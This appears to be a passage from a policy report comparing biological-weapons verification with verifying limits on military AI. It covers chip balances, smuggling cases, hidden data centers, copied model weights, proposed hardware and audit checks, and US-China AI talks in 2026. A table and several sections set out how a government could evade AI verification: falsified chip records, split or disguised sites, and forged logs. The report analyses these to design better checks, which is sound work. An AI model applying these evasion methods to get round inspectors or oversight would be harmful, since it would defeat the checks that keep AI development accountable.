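The members gave the working group three more one-week sessions in 2026. At the second, in August, delegates made progress on the scientific body, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They remained far apart on exports, because some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment while others insist on their right to refuse a sale. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the treaty's secretariat circulated a seventh revision of the draft report on 27 August.

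The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December. According to CBW Events (2026), the members are due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference at that meeting. NTI expects the conference in 2027, and it would decide what to do with the working group's report, if there is one. After three wasted annual meetings, the members may not agree even on the dates.

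### The American proposal for an AI system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than twenty years.

Trump did not explain how the system would work. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a blogger who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, calculates that he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. The White House and the State Department published no plan. The rumor in Geneva was that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had pressed for the passage late in the drafting.

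Specialists disagreed about how much the missing details mattered. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to stop analyzing the proposal and use the political opening. Guthrie, in CBW Events (2025), asked what information a shared system would be trained on. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argued that such a system could help members collect and compare information but could not create a verification regime they had not agreed to.

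The United States sent no working paper to the December session. At a lunchtime event it held on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their yearly forms, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped a campaigner's questions about how anyone would make such a system reliable.

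The uses DiNanno proposes are sensible, and the supply-chain one resembles the method that worked in Iraq. But UNSCOM could do the growth media arithmetic by hand, and the hard part was getting the sales records and counting the drums. Software might matter more in routine monitoring of thousands of lawful buyers, where a person could easily miss an odd pattern. It would still need the records, and governments would still have to let inspectors in to investigate the pattern.

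### Accusations against Russia, and by Russia

In a 2023 compliance report, the US State Department said that Russia "maintains an offensive [biological weapons] program" and is violating the treaty. Russia denies that it has a stockpile or does any illegal work.

NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* discusses satellite images, reported by the Washington Post, of large-scale construction at Sergiev Posad-6, the military virus institute at the town called Zagorsk when Baker and Shevardnadze drove there in 1990. The new buildings look like a high-containment laboratory. The institute's commander, Sergey Borisevich, has called it the "backbone" of Russia's biological defense and said it would develop medical protection for troops and civilians.

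His explanation may be true, but it also matches the Soviet Union's closed legend. NTI thinks the explanation contradicts Russia's official statements that it has "nothing new to declare", though a laboratory still under construction might not have to be declared yet. The visits of the 1990s did not include the institute, so outsiders have little evidence beyond satellite images.

The State Department's confidence alone should not count for too much. American agencies were right to suspect the Soviet Union in 1980 but wrong about Iraq in 2002, when they sounded more certain. The case against Russia is stronger than the one against Iraq was in one way, because the officers who ran the Soviet program went on to run Russia's biological defense and never fully accounted for what they had done. But that is evidence about Russia's record and secrecy, and Iraq also had a bad record and kept secrets.

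After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. It called for consultations under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, then asked the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto.

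Visits would probably settle the charge against Ukraine more easily than the one against Russia. A public health laboratory can show visitors its freezers, records and patients' samples, much as the British company Evans Medical let the Russians visit in 1994. Visitors to Sergiev Posad-6 would see a guarded military laboratory with dangerous viruses and good containment, and their hosts would say it was for defense.

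## What a hidden military AI program would leave to find

No treaty limits military AI the way the BWC limits biological weapons, so no government has had to hide a program from AI inspectors. If governments did agree on such limits, one that cheated might secretly train a powerful new model for its army, or adapt a civilian one to choose targets, read intercepted messages or break into enemy networks. Either project would need equipment, people and information that outsiders might notice.

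Several of the hiding methods in the table come from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which matches detection methods with ways to evade them.

| Part of the program | Trace | Who could see it | How a government could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, shipping and customs records; serial numbers | Makers, distributors, customs officers | Shell companies, false labels, older or home-made chips |
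| Buildings | Construction, cooling equipment, heat | Satellite analysts | Underground sites, heat pumped into water, many small sites |
| Power | New lines, a large steady load | Utilities, satellite analysts | A site inside a power plant |
| Staff | Hiring, travel, sudden silence | Colleagues, families, intelligence services | Small teams, secrecy rules |
| Data | Military images and intercepts, labeling contracts | The army and its contractors | Classified networks |
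| Training runs | Electricity use, traffic between chips, logs | Whoever operates the data center | A false description of the work |
| Weights | Perhaps a log of one large transfer | Whoever runs the network | A portable drive |
| Military units | Courses, manuals, new equipment | Soldiers, allies, enemies who capture a device | A claim that the system is a permitted one |

### Counting chips

Iraq's purchase of 39 tonnes of growth media exposed its weapons program because Iraqi hospitals used too little to explain it. Chips are easier to trace in some ways. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips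 today. Chips also survive use, so an inspector can read a chip's serial number years after a training run, whereas UNSCOM could not count growth media that microbes had already consumed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that even a classified government program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, so sales records from the past few years should include those purchases.

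Buyers can falsify those records. In 2025 American prosecutors charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China without licenses through a California company, ALX Solutions. BusinessLIVE's *Chinese nationals arrested in US for illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* (2025) reports that the company named a customer in Singapore on a $28 million invoice. An American export officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address given. Iraq had similarly named another site on the certificate for a fermenter meant for Al Hakam. In a later case, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*, smugglers allegedly put an invented company's labels on the chips and declared them as generic computer parts.

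American investigators could pursue both cases because the sellers were in the United States. Iraq was similarly vulnerable because its suppliers kept their records abroad. A government that used chips bought from its own companies to break an AI agreement would control many of the records that could expose it.

The biggest difference from growth media is how many lawful uses chips have. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. Most of these are presumably doing ordinary work for businesses and universities. (The figures probably count H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion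 and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 percent of the world total.)

### A chip balance

Suppose a country is known to have bought a million advanced chips and inspectors can find only 940,000. If each of the missing 60,000 can perform 10¹⁵ operations (simple calculations, such as a multiplication) a second, and a training run uses 35 percent of that speed, together they perform

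60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would then take 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about nine months.

The assumed speed is about right for an H100 in the number format commonly used for training, but newer chips are faster. Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, based on Epoch AI's conversions. The 35 percent is a guess at how well a covert operator would use the chips. At 20 percent the run would take nearly 16 months, and at 50 percent a little over six. The run is fifty times the 10²⁵ operations that Wasil and colleagues gave for the largest systems of 2024, so it represents a later generation of models.

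| Chips used for the run | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 H100s | 60,000 | 9 months |
| 60,000 B200s | About 150,000 | 3½ months |
| Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 | 25 days |

The last row is unrealistic because the smuggled chips went to many buyers, and nobody has suggested that they are all in one place. But it shows how much computing power can escape official records.

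The result also depends on what an agreement forbids. The 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a total the 60,000 chips could reach in about 13 hours. Other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁷, which the same chips would take 18 months to reach.

A chip balance would be less conclusive than the growth-media balance in Iraq, where the shortfall was far too large for any plausible error in the hospital figures to explain. The 60,000 missing chips are only 0.3 percent of the world's stock, so a 1 percent error in a worldwide balance would be about 200,000 chips, more than three times as many as the run needs.

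A government could also remove 60,000 chips in January, finish the run in September, and return the chips before an annual count in December. Or it could fake the count. In written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen cited a press investigation which found that smugglers who expected an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers. False entries similarly made Iraq's missile count add up.

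A government could do the forbidden work on chips it had declared, so it might not need to hide any. Inspectors would then have to account for how the chips were used as well as where they were. If they could explain 95 percent of what a million chips did in a year, the other 5 percent would equal 50,000 chips working full time. Iraq's growth media did not pose this problem, because making anthrax used up the media and Iraq could not then show it to inspectors.

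### The missing chips at Megaspeed

The closest real example of a chip balance concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to Thairath, a Thai newspaper, customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Epoch AI quotes press reports that Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The gap is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports. If those 50,000 chips were mostly B200s, as Epoch AI assumes, they could complete the nine-month run in about five months.

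The American investigation of Megaspeed resembled UNSCOM's. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the next month visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive. Officials have not announced charges.

Nobody has publicly explained the gap. Some of the chips may have been in storage or in transit when Nvidia counted, and Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that after months of work, Malaysian officials had still not established whether the company's local subsidiary had re-exported any. The prime minister said there was no evidence that it had. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

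Megaspeed's case should be easier to investigate than most, because American officials could ask Nvidia for records and visit Megaspeed. But Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware, so its sales records may not show who ended up with them.

Estimates of total smuggling are even less certain. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody knows what share of cases is discovered. That range is many times wider than 60,000 chips, so a program that needed that many could be hidden within it.

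### Buildings and power

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. The 60,000 chips would therefore need about 72 megawatts, as much as 66,000 homes. Satellites can see the transmission lines for a load that size, and the 2025 draft treaty's commentary points out that burying the lines would take a long time and also be visible.

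Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellite analysts can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A 2,000-square-meter building could hold that many chips, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few buildings of its size have. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside.

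A government could therefore split the chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run spread across 20 data centers of 5,000 chips each, connected by fast networks. They think that developers will probably be able to train large models this way, and that a state could easily afford it even if it cost 30 percent more. States can also generate tens of megawatts out of sight, as they do in nuclear submarines.

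Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though sites near the top of that range would be hard to conceal. Their 10-megawatt detection threshold is based on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

A government might do better to leave the building in view and disguise its purpose. Estimates of the number of data centers above 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325, not counting the 137 large cryptocurrency mines that officials have identified in the United States. A military site could pass as a commercial cloud provider, with real customers to support the cover story, as many of Biopreparat's plants had. Even unusual features can have a commercial explanation. The Washington Times (2025) described China's first underwater computing center,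 in Hainan, which private researchers found was running assistants based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Seawater can hide heat from an infrared camera, but it is also a cheap coolant.

An analyst who measured a data center's electricity use could estimate how many operations it performed. The estimate would be the same whether a model was for a bank or an army, so the analyst would learn no more about the model's purpose than an inspector learned about Al Hakam's purpose from its fermenters.

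### Staff, data and users

People could explain what the data center was for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests watching for unusual hiring and chip rentals, protecting whistleblowers, and interviewing researchers and the people close to them. According to the paper, monitoring published research would work mainly against governments that aren't trying to hide their work.

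Biopreparat gives a very rough idea of how often such a program might lose an insider. It had one senior defector for about every 3,400 person-years worked by people cleared to know about the weapons program. At that rate, an AI program with 1,000 such people would lose one every three or four years, and a team of 30 would lose one every 113 years. This rate comes from a single defection in a police state, and AI researchers would probably leak more often because in many countries they can travel and change jobs. Still, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably expose small-scale use, because so few people need to be involved.

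Most of the people who helped build a military system might not know they had. If a company trained a civilian model and the army later adapted it, the company's engineers could truthfully tell an interviewer that they had never worked on a weapon. Soviet anti-plague researchers could honestly say much the same.

The data used for the adaptation would be far more revealing than the chips. A model trained on thousands of labeled images of enemy air defenses has an obvious military purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict specialized military models by limiting the data they train on, such as weapons data. But an army collects most such data itself and keeps it on classified networks, where outsiders could see it only through a leak, theft or an unusually intrusive inspection.

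The military units using the AI would be the hardest part of the program to keep secret for long. An army has to train operators, write manuals and install equipment, and an enemy may capture some of the equipment. Operators could describe what the system does, but they would rarely know what data it was trained on or how much computing power the training took. Soviet weapons scientists, by contrast, knew about the weapons but could only guess at the army's plans. If the agreement allowed some military AI, seeing a system in use would not prove a violation.

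### Weights can be copied

A model's weights leave much less evidence than chips. Some developers have published models with about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, these take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so the developer is missing nothing. A country that secretly receives a copy has no purchase for inspectors to find. A material balance cannot work for something that anyone can duplicate so easily. The developer's network logs might show the transfer, but only if someone checks them and the thief has not altered them. If the developer has already published the weights, a download by an army's contractor looks like any other.

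Model weights are more like the seed cultures that UN inspectors never found in Iraq than like growth media. But an army needs chips to use the weights, just as Iraq needed fermenters to make weapons from the cultures. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model fits on 16 of them, or two standard servers. The two servers would draw about as much power as 18 homes. The 2025 draft treaty would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, so a government running one copy could be right at the threshold.

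A country can also train models on chips abroad and bring the files home. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips in data centers there, and planned to take the models home. Satellite images of China would not have shown this training. The evidence was in Malaysia, in rental contracts, payments and travel records. American rules allow Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad, so a rental may not look suspicious.

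### Adapting a civilian model

An army that starts with an existing model can skip the part of training that takes the most computation and only fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized set of data. The 2025 draft treaty would ban fine-tuning runs above 10²³ operations, one five-thousandth of the large run in the chip balance. One hundred H100s at 35 percent use would reach that limit in about 33 days, and they would fit in a shipping container that satellites cannot tell from any other.

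Armies can get that many chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. If the chips were all H100s in one place, they could reach the limit in about two months. C4ADS did not show that anyone used them for military work, and universities have other reasons to buy AI chips. C4ADS found the purchases because the buyers had listed the chips in public contracts, and a secret program would presumably be more careful.

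Baker and colleagues mostly leave small-scale AI out of their analysis. They consider how to check work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly because checking smaller uses would require monitoring ordinary computers. In listing rules that an agreement might contain, they note that for limits on military models "small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications".

An adapted civilian model may not be good enough. Fine-tuning it to recognize vehicles may take little compute, but teaching it broad new skills could take far more. The quality of the model the army could buy, steal or download would also limit the army.

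### Whether the large or the small part matters

People who think governments could verify an AI agreement are usually thinking of large training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, a serious effort by governments could make it possible to check rules on AI in data centers within a few years. To hide a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a government would have to conceal tens of thousands of chips, tens of megawatts of power use and a skilled staff, all at once. Each might escape notice separately, but supplier records, satellite images and informants would give investigators several independent chances to detect the run.

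This argument gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years, the nine-month run would need only about 6,700 H100s and 8 megawatts, which is below what satellites can reliably detect. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, which would reduce the power to about 3 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart note that governments with more chips would benefit from the same improvements and could still train stronger models. A violator might therefore find it easier to hide an older level of ability than the newest one.

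A military AI program may not need to hide a large training run. A company can openly train a model for civilian customers, and an army can then adapt it in secret. Inspectors could verify every large training run in the world and still miss the adaptation.

How much that matters depends on where the military advantage comes from. If an army needs the strongest model, or must run thousands of copies at once to attack networks or coordinate a whole front, it will need so many chips that investigators have a fair chance of finding them. If a narrow tool based on a downloaded model is enough, it will leave little evidence except the data, the small team that built it and the soldiers who use it. The answer probably varies by task, and armies have little reason to publish evidence that would settle it.

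## Proposed checks on military AI, tested against the two cases

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement focus on large groups of chips, because outsiders are most likely to notice those. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that the work a government declares is what it claims to be and that the government has left nothing out, whether at data centers the inspectors know about or somewhere else.

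Iraq's declarations show why inspectors need to do both. Iraq admitted that ten researchers had worked at Salman Pak and produced ten papers. UNSCOM could have replicated every result in those papers without learning anything about Al Hakam.

Wasil and colleagues sort checks by how much cooperation each needs from the suspected country. The table sorts the main proposals the same way and adds readiness estimates from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart.

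| Check | What it relies on | What the suspected country must allow | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Sales records, serial numbers, cameras | Visits to data centers | Could start now |
| Location signals | Timed replies from each chip and a secret key inside it | New or modified chips | Needs better chip security |
| Re-running declared work | Complete records and a data center both sides trust | Access to records and code | Trusted data centers don't exist yet |
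| Reporting devices in or beside chips | Tamper-resistant hardware | Installation, often before the work begins | Years of research for most versions |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff who are able and willing to talk | Private contact with staff | Ready, but of uncertain value |
| Intelligence | Satellites, intercepts, customs and bank records, informants | Nothing | In use |

### Where the chips are

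A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin with existing tools by visiting data centers, counting the chips, and installing cameras to check that no chips are removed. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because few companies make the chips.

Servers at known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a question and timing the reply. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 150 km away. A slow reply would not prove that the chip is farther away, because networks also cause delays. Each chip would sign its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the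 chip appear to be somewhere else.

Iraq moved fermenters between inspections, so successive teams' counts did not match. A registry would have helped with that, but it would have done much less against a civilian front. Iraq declared Al Hakam in May 1991, so UNSCOM knew where the plant's fermenters were for four years before Iraq admitted what they had made. A registry of Biopreparat's equipment would have listed medicine plants, many of which did make medicine.

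### What the chips are doing

An operator can switch chips from lawful to forbidden work without moving them, so inspectors would also need to know how the chips are used. In "compute accounting", the operator logs every job and the chip-hours it took (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). Inspectors check the log, then work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

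The lower the limit on a run's size, the more exact the log must be. A data center with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours a year. At 35 percent of the chips' full speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the 2025 draft treaty's limit, takes about 790,000 chip-hours. That is 0.45 percent of the year's total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of the data center's time to rule out one such run. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, the same data center would need four and a half years to reach it, so a much rougher log would be enough.

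Inspectors could test the log by re-running a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. If an operator had falsified 5 percent of the segments of a declared training run, the chance that 60 randomly chosen segments were all genuine would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so a fairly small sample would usually expose the fraud. This assumes that a false segment always fails the test. But Baker and colleagues list recognizing code and data prepared to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

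UNSCOM had no comparable test, so Iraq could adjust its production figures until they accounted for the missing growth media. Inspectors who re-run a job can measure how many chip-hours it takes, so an operator would find it harder to explain missing hours by overstating how many its lawful work used.

The records also have to survive until inspectors arrive. Five years after Iraqi crews scrubbed Al Hakam, inspectors still found anthrax spores beside its fence. A data center's staff could delete a log in seconds and leave no such trace. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Without those logs, inspectors who gave notice would have less to go on than the visitors to the Soviet institutes in 1991, who saw chambers and milling machines that their hosts could not explain.

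One remedy is to move some evidence out of the operator's control while the work is under way. The operator could regularly hand over hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A hash does not reveal a file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. This would make a replaced file detectable, though the operator could still destroy the original.

Devices attached to the chips could collect evidence without relying on the operator's honesty. Baker and colleagues describe taps that would read the traffic between chips, and power meters that would help estimate the total work the chips had done. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would save copies of a chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. The processor could also limit which other chips that chip connected to, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it.

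Devices like these come closer than any other technical proposal to exposing a civilian front, because they record the work rather than the equipment. A similar sensor in Al Hakam's fermenters in 1989 could have recorded what was growing there. But Iraq accepted tags and cameras only after it had lost a war and stopped making agents, and the Soviet Union never accepted anything similar. A record of the computation also would not always reveal its purpose, because a model that recognizes vehicles in aerial photographs could serve a traffic agency or an artillery unit.

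Scher and Thiergart also propose restricting what chips can do. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data to keep their copies of it in step, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections out of each group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group could serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. The limit would hold whatever the operator claimed to be doing. But an army could still use a finished model and do some fine-tuning. At 35 percent of full speed, 128 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit on fine-tuning in about 26 days.

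None of these checks deals well with secret destruction. If a government admitted that it had trained a forbidden model and claimed to have deleted it, inspectors would have nothing like the bomb fragments that crews dug up in Iraq, and the government might have kept a copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a closely monitored data center. The security has to be in place before training starts, so it could not settle a claim about an existing model.

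### Getting people to talk

Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their value unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are, and how well they lie.

Wasil and colleagues cite a program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties resulting from their reports. Three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money received $83 million after the bank agreed to a $415 million settlement. The program works partly because the regulator is independent of the banks. A Soviet scientist could have reported Biopreparat only to the government that ran it, and Iraqi staff had signed secrecy papers under threat of death. A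 domestic whistleblower protection law would have been useless in either country. An international program would have to offer informants a safe way to contact foreigners and a home abroad, probably for their families as well.

Governments can also prevent staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. If they interviewed everyone, no employee would attract suspicion by talking to them. Frightened staff might still say nothing useful, but interviews can expose a false story even if nobody confesses, as when the Iraqis changed the date they gave for the start of animal feed work at Al Hakam.

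An insider's report is far more useful when inspectors have a right to follow it up. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found that Iran had broken its obligations. When Pasechnik defected, no inspectors had a right to follow up his report, and Western specialists waited about 15 months to see a Soviet institute.

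Judging by the Soviet defection rate, insider reporting seems to work least well against small teams, and AI systems may make teams smaller by doing some of the engineering. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would also help only if the suspected government used such a system for its secret work, and that government would have a strong reason to choose another.

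### What intelligence can add

Governments can watch each other without an agreement, but an agreement can make it easier. Under the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar promises for AI. As a model for checks on chips, they point to Blue Lantern, an American program that checks arms exports before and after shipment.

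Export checks suit a country that buys abroad under false names, as Iraq did. They would have revealed little about the Soviet program, which relied mainly on its own industry and its allies. Intelligence led American analysts to suspect the Soviet program by 1980, but outsiders could not examine the evidence, and similar confidence about Iraq in 2002 was mistaken. Baker and colleagues list as a weakness that third parties find it hard to verify an intelligence agency's claims. Intelligence is therefore more useful for choosing sites to inspect than for persuading other governments that a violation has occurred.

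### Inspecting a model without taking it

Inspections could spread the capability that the agreement was meant to limit. An inspector who received a copy of a military model's weights would have the model itself, whereas one who toured Al Hakam could not take away its production line. The software around the model could also reveal which targets an army looks for and what its sensors miss. A government might also worry about spying, since American agents used UNSCOM's camera network to eavesdrop on Iraq. In their case studies of past treaties, Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more openness about AI only if those governments think its dangers are greater.

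Several proposals would let inspectors get answers about a model without seeing it. One uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides its data from everyone. Inspectors would send in a test, and only the agreed result would come out. They would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one the army used, perhaps by comparing hashes. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state.

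Re-running declared work creates the same conflict, since whoever does it needs the code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest small data centers that both sides guard together. Limits on connections between chips are less intrusive, because inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. Scher and Thiergart also mention that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a model and report only the agreed findings, though they say this depends on favorable progress in AI.

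Both sides would still have to trust the hardware. Chinese officials might suspect a hidden weakness in a device that an American company designed, and American officials would worry about one made in China. Baker and colleagues propose publishing the designs, then scanning finished chips to confirm that they match. They list how to do the comparison as an open problem.

Inspectors using sealed tests would also still have to decide what to test for. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages. A government that wants to find out whether a model could recognize its tanks might have to supply pictures of them, which it may not want to share either.

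This technology could fix part of what went wrong with managed access in Russia, which Kelly thought failed because it needed a fully cooperative host. A sealed test would let an honest host answer inspectors without revealing secrets, but a dishonest host could refuse the test, and inspectors would again have to guess why. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, so that nobody would have to prove what the host was hiding. But Iraq turned inspectors away in June 1996 even though it was already obliged to admit them to any site.

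Few of these tools are ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they thought one design for a secure processor could be ready for testing in under two years. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues were still asking for suitable network taps, power sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, and concluded that each of their six kinds of check could eventually verify compliance on its own. But their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and the finding covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. They expect a determined government to be able to get around the hardware until it improves.

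### What governments had agreed by December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Both were responsible for the economy, not arms control.

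At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November. The official American and Chinese texts, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. They cover the risks and benefits of AI but contain nothing about inspections or military systems.

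On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help verification later, because inspectors would need tests that both sides accept. But sharing them does not give either government a way to check the other's models.

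A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computer systems. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

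The Sverdlovsk outbreak shows the limits of such a channel. The Soviet Foreign Ministry answered American questions about it within days, but the Americans could not check the claim that infected meat was the cause. A channel for AI incidents may work better for accidents at companies, which neither government has much reason to hide. A government running a secret military program would be unlikely to report an accident in it.

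The closest thing to an agreement on military AI came from the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

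Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

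Human involvement would also be very hard to verify with the checks researchers have proposed. Counting chips and re-running training jobs can show how a government built a model, but not who approves an attack. An inspector would need the army's own records of its operations, which are among the last things it would share. Even genuine records might not settle the matter, because an officer who approved each of a machine's recommendations within seconds would leave the same record as one who had thought about them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

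Neither side seems eager to go further. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow.

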